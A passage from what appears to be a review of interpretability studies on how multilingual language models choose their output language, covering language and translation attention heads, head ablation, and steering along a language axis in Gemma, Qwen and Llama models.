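They tested models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama families, translating between English and ten other languages in both directions. Only five to ten heads, less than 1 percent of the total, stood out, and they were mostly the same in all 20 directions. The two groups overlapped little. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the top 5 percent of each had a Jaccard index of 0.13, meaning the heads in both lists made up 13 percent of the heads in either.

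Switching off 1 percent of the heads had different effects depending on the direction of translation:

| Heads switched off | From English into another language | From another language into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Quality collapses and the output mixes languages | Quality falls gradually and the output stays in English |
| Translation heads | Quality falls gradually, often with the source repeated | Quality falls sharply and the output stays in English |

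Random heads caused less damage. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that English is the default because it dominates the training data, so the model needs the language heads mainly to write in other languages. This fits the English stage in Gemma-3-4B. Zhang and colleagues also saw signs of English inside Llama-2-7B. When the model translated "book" from German or Russian into Chinese, the contributions of its feed-forward blocks in layers 16 to 26 were closer to the English word than to the word in other languages. That comparison covers only one word and involves no intervention.

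Lasnier and colleagues then tested whether the heads' outputs could replace the instructions. They gave the model a sentence with no examples and no language name, and added the average outputs of the top 1 percent of language heads and 1 percent of translation heads. The translations were about as good as those from a prompt that named both languages. Adding only one kind of output gave poor translations.

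The researchers could combine the language output from one translation direction with the translation output from another. The model still translated into the language given by the language heads, and the quality barely changed, except for low-resource languages such as Wolof. This extends the separation of meaning and language from single words to whole sentences. When they converted a language vector for French into tokens, the results included "French" and "Quebec", while the translation vectors produced unrelated tokens in many scripts.

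Both studies found that a small share of heads is responsible for much of the translation. The difference between 5 percent and 1 percent doesn't mean much, because Zhang and colleagues counted every head above a fixed threshold, while Lasnier and colleagues described the few that stood out. Lasnier and colleagues analysed Llama-2-7B for English to Chinese and found that four of Zhang and colleagues' top five heads were language heads. That makes sense, since the "Nothing" edit removes the name of the language and keeps the source word.

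But the head that Zhang and colleagues ranked first, in the last layer, had almost no effect in the other analysis. The choice of donor may explain this. If the head writes the specific translated word, replacing its output with the output from a "Nothing" prompt would remove that word and lower its logit. Restoring an average over many prompts wouldn't bring the word back, because the average mixes different words. Neither study tested this explanation.

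### Reading the language and controlling it

As with repeated names, a researcher may be able to read the language from an internal vector without knowing whether the model uses that information to choose its output. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) compared reading the language with controlling it in Qwen3.5-2B (24 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (16 layers).

Srivastav collected vectors from 20,000 pairs of matching sentences and looked for the main directions along which they varied. At each layer, the direction that best separated the two languages became the language axis $d$. If $\mu$ is the average vector and $\Delta$ is the average distance between the languages along the axis, the two interventions on a vector $h$ are

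$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,\Delta\, d, \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - \big[(h-\mu)^{\top} d\big]\, d$$

Steering pushes the vector towards the other language with strength $\alpha$. Ablation removes the vector's component along the axis and leaves the rest unchanged. As a control, Srivastav also pushed the vector by the same amount in random directions. The prompts were ordinary sentences, and the model replied to them instead of translating them. The table shows the share of Chinese characters in Qwen's replies.

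| Prompt | Intervention | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|
| English | None | 0% |
| English | Steering towards Chinese, layer 18 | 99.4% |
| English | Random direction, layer 18 | 2.7% |
| Chinese | None | 89.0% |
| Chinese | Steering towards English, layer 18 | 0.1% |
| Chinese | Random direction, layer 18 | 86.6% |
| Chinese | Ablation, early or middle layers | about 89% |
| Chinese | Ablation, layer 24 | 17.6% |

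Steering shows that the axis can control the output language. But the early and middle layers also have an axis that separates English from Chinese, and removing it changed almost nothing. Later layers may rebuild the signal from the Chinese tokens in the prompt, or the model may also store the same information in other directions. Srivastav favours the second explanation, partial redundancy, in part because ablation was even less complete for Spanish.

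The large effect at layer 24 doesn't necessarily mean that the model chooses the language there. Layer 24 is the last layer, so changing its output is close to changing the logits directly. The steering result for English prompts also used $\alpha = 5$, which moves the vector five times the usual distance between the languages. An unedited prompt would probably never produce such a vector. So the experiment shows what the direction can do, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

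When ablation did work, the replies to Chinese prompts shifted towards English. In Llama, the share of Chinese characters fell from 93.4 to 26 percent. This is better evidence of an English default than the "love" example, because the model couldn't have produced English by copying its input. (Random pushes also caused some switching in Llama's late layers, so its steering results are less specific than Qwen's.)

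Steering can produce the correct output language without preserving the content. In one of Srivastav's published examples, the input was an English sentence about a professor of medicine. The unsteered model commented on the professor, but the steered model asked in Spanish what the user's question was about. Srivastav nevertheless describes the steered replies as keeping their meaning. The study measured language, repetition and variety, and left reference-based measures of translation quality for future work.

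Qian and Scherrer found that how well a few sparse features captured the target language did not indicate whether an intervention could change the output language. In Gemma-3-4B, 50 features accounted for 91 to 95 percent of the average difference between closely related target languages at layers 24 and 25. Editing the language features there had no more effect than the matched donor, which switched only 6 to 7 percent of outputs, compared with 0 to 3 percent without a patch. At layer 15, 50 features accounted for 48 percent of the difference between English and other targets. Replacing the whole vector or adding the mean difference at the switching layer put 76 to 97 percent of outputs into English, but editing the selected features had no effect.

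Deng and colleagues did change the language with sparse features, but they edited groups of features across many layers, while Qian and Scherrer edited three to seven features in one layer at one position. The two studies also used different models and languages. The failure in Gemma-3-4B is therefore evidence that those few features at that position don't control the language, but a larger set might.
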